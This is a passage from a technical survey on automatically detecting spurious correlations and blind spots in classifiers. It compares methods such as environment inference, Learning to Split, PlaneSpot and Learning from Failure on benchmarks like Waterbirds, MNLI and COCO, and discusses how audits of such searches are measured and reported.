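If the reference model uses colour, one group will mostly contain digits whose colour matches the label, and the other will mostly contain the exceptions. Colour then predicts opposite labels in the two groups, so the new model has to use shape.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method given the true groups. It worked better when the reference model was only partly trained, probably because models learn the background early.

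Lin and colleagues then tried the method on both worlds from the example. In the test images, the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Training method | Accuracy when shape is core | Accuracy when colour is core |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant learning with recorded sources | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Environment inference discarded colour in both worlds. When colour was the core feature, the resulting model relied on shape and did far worse than one trained normally.

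Creager and colleagues found the same weakness by changing how many labels they flipped at random. The standard version flips 25%, which makes shape a worse predictor than colour. When they flipped fewer than 10%, shape became the better predictor and the reference model learned it. Ordinary training then did well, but environment inference failed. A reference model built to use only colour solved this at every noise level, but building one requires knowing that colour is the bias.

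### Splits that a model cannot generalise across

Bao and Barzilay (2022), in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, avoid relying on a single model's mistakes. A network called the Splitter divides the data into a training part and a test part, and a second network, the Predictor, learns from the training part. After each round, the Splitter learns to move correctly predicted examples out of the test part, and a new Predictor starts from scratch. The process stops when the gap in the Predictor's performance between the two parts stops growing.

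Without limits, the Splitter could make the Predictor fail trivially, by leaving it almost no training data or by putting all the positive examples in one part. Bao and Barzilay therefore minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}} + D\big(P(z)\,\|\,P_0\big) + \sum_{j \in \{0,1\}} D\big(P(y \mid z=j)\,\|\,P(y)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gap}}$ is the Splitter's error in separating correct from incorrect predictions, $z$ is 1 for the training part and 0 for the test part, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. $P_0$ puts 75% of the data in the training part. The last term keeps the proportions of the labels similar in both parts. The 75% comes from research on minorities in human populations, which has little bearing on how many exceptions a dataset contains.

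A BERT model classified 79.4% of MNLI test examples correctly after a random split and 27.8% after the learned split, which is below chance for three labels. In the learned split, negation words appeared mostly with contradictions in the training part and mostly with the other labels in the test part. The method had therefore found the best-known bias in the dataset without being told about it. Retraining the model with the splits raised worst-group accuracy on MNLI from 60.4% to 72.1%, compared with 77.7% when the true groups were known.

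The identification argument still applies. The Splitter would receive the same 10,000 coloured digits in both worlds, so a split by colour wouldn't show whether colour is a bias or a core feature. A learned split can also reflect wrong labels. If the Splitter puts all the mislabelled examples in the test part, training a model to do well on that part will make it memorise the errors.

Bao and Barzilay acknowledge that their method fails when the data have no exceptions, for example if every samoyed is on grass and every polar bear is in snow. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need exceptions because it looks for spurious correlations in a model's weights. It could reveal that a model associates grass with samoyeds, but the judgement that grass is the wrong cue has to come from outside the data.

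### Measuring how many biases a method misses

To measure recall, the share of real biases that a method finds, we need a complete list of those biases. Researchers can usually list only the biases that they planted or already knew about. An incomplete list also makes false alarms hard to count, because a slice that matches nothing on it may reflect a real bias.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, created models with known blind spots, which are groups of images on which a model does much worse. They trained the models to detect squares in artificial images of simple shapes, and planted one to three blind spots in each model by mislabelling the training images in those groups. They then checked that the models failed on those groups and almost nowhere else, which gave them a complete list of each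 model's blind spots.

They also planted blind spots in models trained on COCO photographs. The discovery rate in the table is the share of planted blind spots that each method found.

| Method | Discovery rate, artificial images | False discoveries, artificial images | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
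| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

Every method did much worse on photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues judged matches more leniently there. They could not calculate false discoveries for photographs because the models tested on them probably had natural blind spots as well.

Discovery rates fell as the number of blind spots rose, partly because the methods merged several into one. On photographs, all four methods were worse at finding narrow blind spots, such as elephants with people, than broad ones, such as zebras. Earlier tests of slice discovery mostly used models with a single planted blind spot, so their results were probably too optimistic.

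Even these rates may not carry over to natural biases, because blind spots created by mislabelling may differ from those that arise by themselves, as Plumb and colleagues note. A high discovery rate also doesn't guarantee that a method is useful. Plumb and colleagues' own method, PlaneSpot, found more blind spots than Domino, but in the user study by Johnson and colleagues, Domino's slices led to more correct hypotheses.

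Many evaluations don't measure recall in this way. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that a method may split one known slice into several or merge several into one, so recall depends heavily on the rule for matching them. Most studies report precision among the top few examples instead. Konforti and colleagues, for example, compare each known slice $S_i^*$ with whichever discovered slice $S_j$ fits it best:

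$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \max_j P_{10}(S_i^*, S_j)$$

Here $t$ is the number of known slices, and $P_{10}$ is precision at 10, as in the comparison with Domino. A method that returns 20 slices can get a perfect score if one of them matches the only known slice, whether the other 19 are real discoveries or meaningless.

*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) states that error slices "have no ground truths" because people define and label the attributes of the same images differently. For example, one annotator may label an image "cluttered background" and another may label it "indoors".

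The number of error slices a method finds depends heavily on how it defines them. HiBug2 asks GPT for attributes, labels every image with them and looks for combinations of attributes on which a classifier does badly. On photographs of five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, it found 1,086 of these error slices for one classifier. A slice needed only ten images and an accuracy at least 20 points below average. If a classifier is right 80% of the time regardless of the attributes, about 3% of ten-image slices will have an accuracy of 50% or less by chance, which is low enough to count as an error slice.

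The slices also overlap, so counting them is a poor way to estimate the number of separate faults. When Chen and colleagues retrained the classifier on white, sitting teddy bears, its accuracy on that slice rose from 50.0% to 87.5%, and its accuracy on overlapping slices rose slightly too.

### Whether benchmark biases resemble real ones

Even a method that finds every planted bias may fail on real data if real biases have a different form. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, separate two properties of a bias. The magnitude of a feature $a$ is how far its presence shifts the distribution of labels:

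$$\rho_a = D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(y)\,\|\,P(y \mid a)\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Prevalence is the share of examples that contain a feature whose magnitude exceeds some threshold.

Suppose the task is to tell men from women in 1,000 photographs, 500 of men and 500 of women. A skateboard appears in 80 of the photographs, 72 of them of men. The skateboard's presence has a magnitude of 0.51. Its absence has a magnitude of 0.002, because 428 of the other 920 photographs show a man, close to half. With a threshold of 0.1, only the 80 photographs with a skateboard count, so prevalence is 8%. In Waterbirds, by contrast, every image has a background that strongly predicts the label, so prevalence is 100%.

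Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 0.08 for the link between gender and skateboards in COCO. The prevalence was 0.15 for race in COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for convicted criminals, and 1 in the usual benchmarks. The COCO and COMPAS figures each cover one chosen attribute, and other biases in the same data may be more widespread. Still, it is unusual for every example in a dataset to contain a strong cue, as in these benchmarks.

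The difference affects methods that assume models learn biases first. Learning from Failure trains one model to pick up the bias, then gives more weight to the examples that model gets wrong. The table shows accuracy on a balanced test set of coloured digits.

| Bias in the training data | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure |
|---|---|---|
| High magnitude, high prevalence | 53.4% | 64.6% |
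| High magnitude, low prevalence | 89.8% | 63.3% |
| Low magnitude, low prevalence | 91.7% | 69.7% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% |

The method helped only on data that resembled the usual benchmarks. When few images contain a cue, the first model has to learn the digits themselves. The method then gives little weight to the ordinary images this model gets right, even though they are the best source of information about shape.

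Kuang and colleagues largely fixed this by shuffling patches of each image while training the first model, so that it could not learn shapes. Accuracy on the unbiased data rose to 93.2%. But the fix requires knowing that shape is the core feature, which is another assumption from outside the data.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) found a similar drop when testing SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps to find groups of images that a model handles in similar ways. SpRAy's group labels were considerably less accurate on other datasets than on a simple one made of squares. When the true groups differ greatly in size, SpRAy may also pick up a feature that varies by chance.

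### Shared biases and combinations of cues

If dermatologists everywhere place rulers beside suspicious lesions, comparing hospitals will not reveal that the ruler is a spurious feature. Grouping images by hospital does not change the relation between rulers and melanoma, so Lin and colleagues' second condition fails. Features that leave no visible mark are even harder to find, as the experiments with blurred images showed.

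A search that checks one attribute at a time can miss cues that work only in combination. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 60% of white bears indoors and 60% of brown bears outdoors, but all white bears outdoors and all brown bears indoors. If the four groups are the same size, its accuracy is 80% for each colour and each setting, so the search will find nothing.

The computation needed to check every combination grows quickly. With 72 attributes there are 2,556 pairs and 59,640 sets of three, and each set can have many combinations of values. HiBug2 saves time by dropping any slice with fewer than ten images, since adding another attribute cannot make the slice larger. It cannot drop a slice just because its accuracy is normal, since a more specific slice within it may have low accuracy, as with the bears.

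The size limit can hide biases that appear only when several properties occur together. If three independent properties each occur in 10% of 10,000 images, about ten images will have all three. Adding a fourth such property leaves about one image, which is too few to reveal a pattern.

*FACTS* (2023), which exaggerates a model's reliance on correlations before looking for slices, assumes that no example contains more than one spurious attribute, so it excludes combinations from the start. Ravuru and Srivastava allow several per example, but their edits can't separate the effects of features that occur together.

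### Reporting a partial search

Automatic discovery can still be useful when it doesn't find every slice. In a bear-classification experiment, Chen and colleagues added 500 training images chosen to match the slices that HiBug2 had found. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% after adding 500 random images.

Confirming a bias is easier than ruling biases out, because an edit that changes only one feature can show that a model relies on it, even if the search missed other biases. A search that finds nothing supports only a narrow conclusion, so its report should state which attributes and combinations it covered, the smallest group it examined, and the assumption it used to call a feature spurious.

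An audit report should also state the smallest effect the search could reliably detect. For a group of 100 images on which a model is right 90% of the time, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so an auditor could easily miss a real drop of 5 points. Auditors can estimate the detection limit directly by planting biases of several sizes and counting how many the search finds, but the estimate applies only to biases that resemble the planted ones.

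Correcting a bias requires more caution than reporting it, because the correction can increase the model's reliance on another bias, as happened with UrbanCars. Plumb and colleagues warn that the developer may not know about the second bias.
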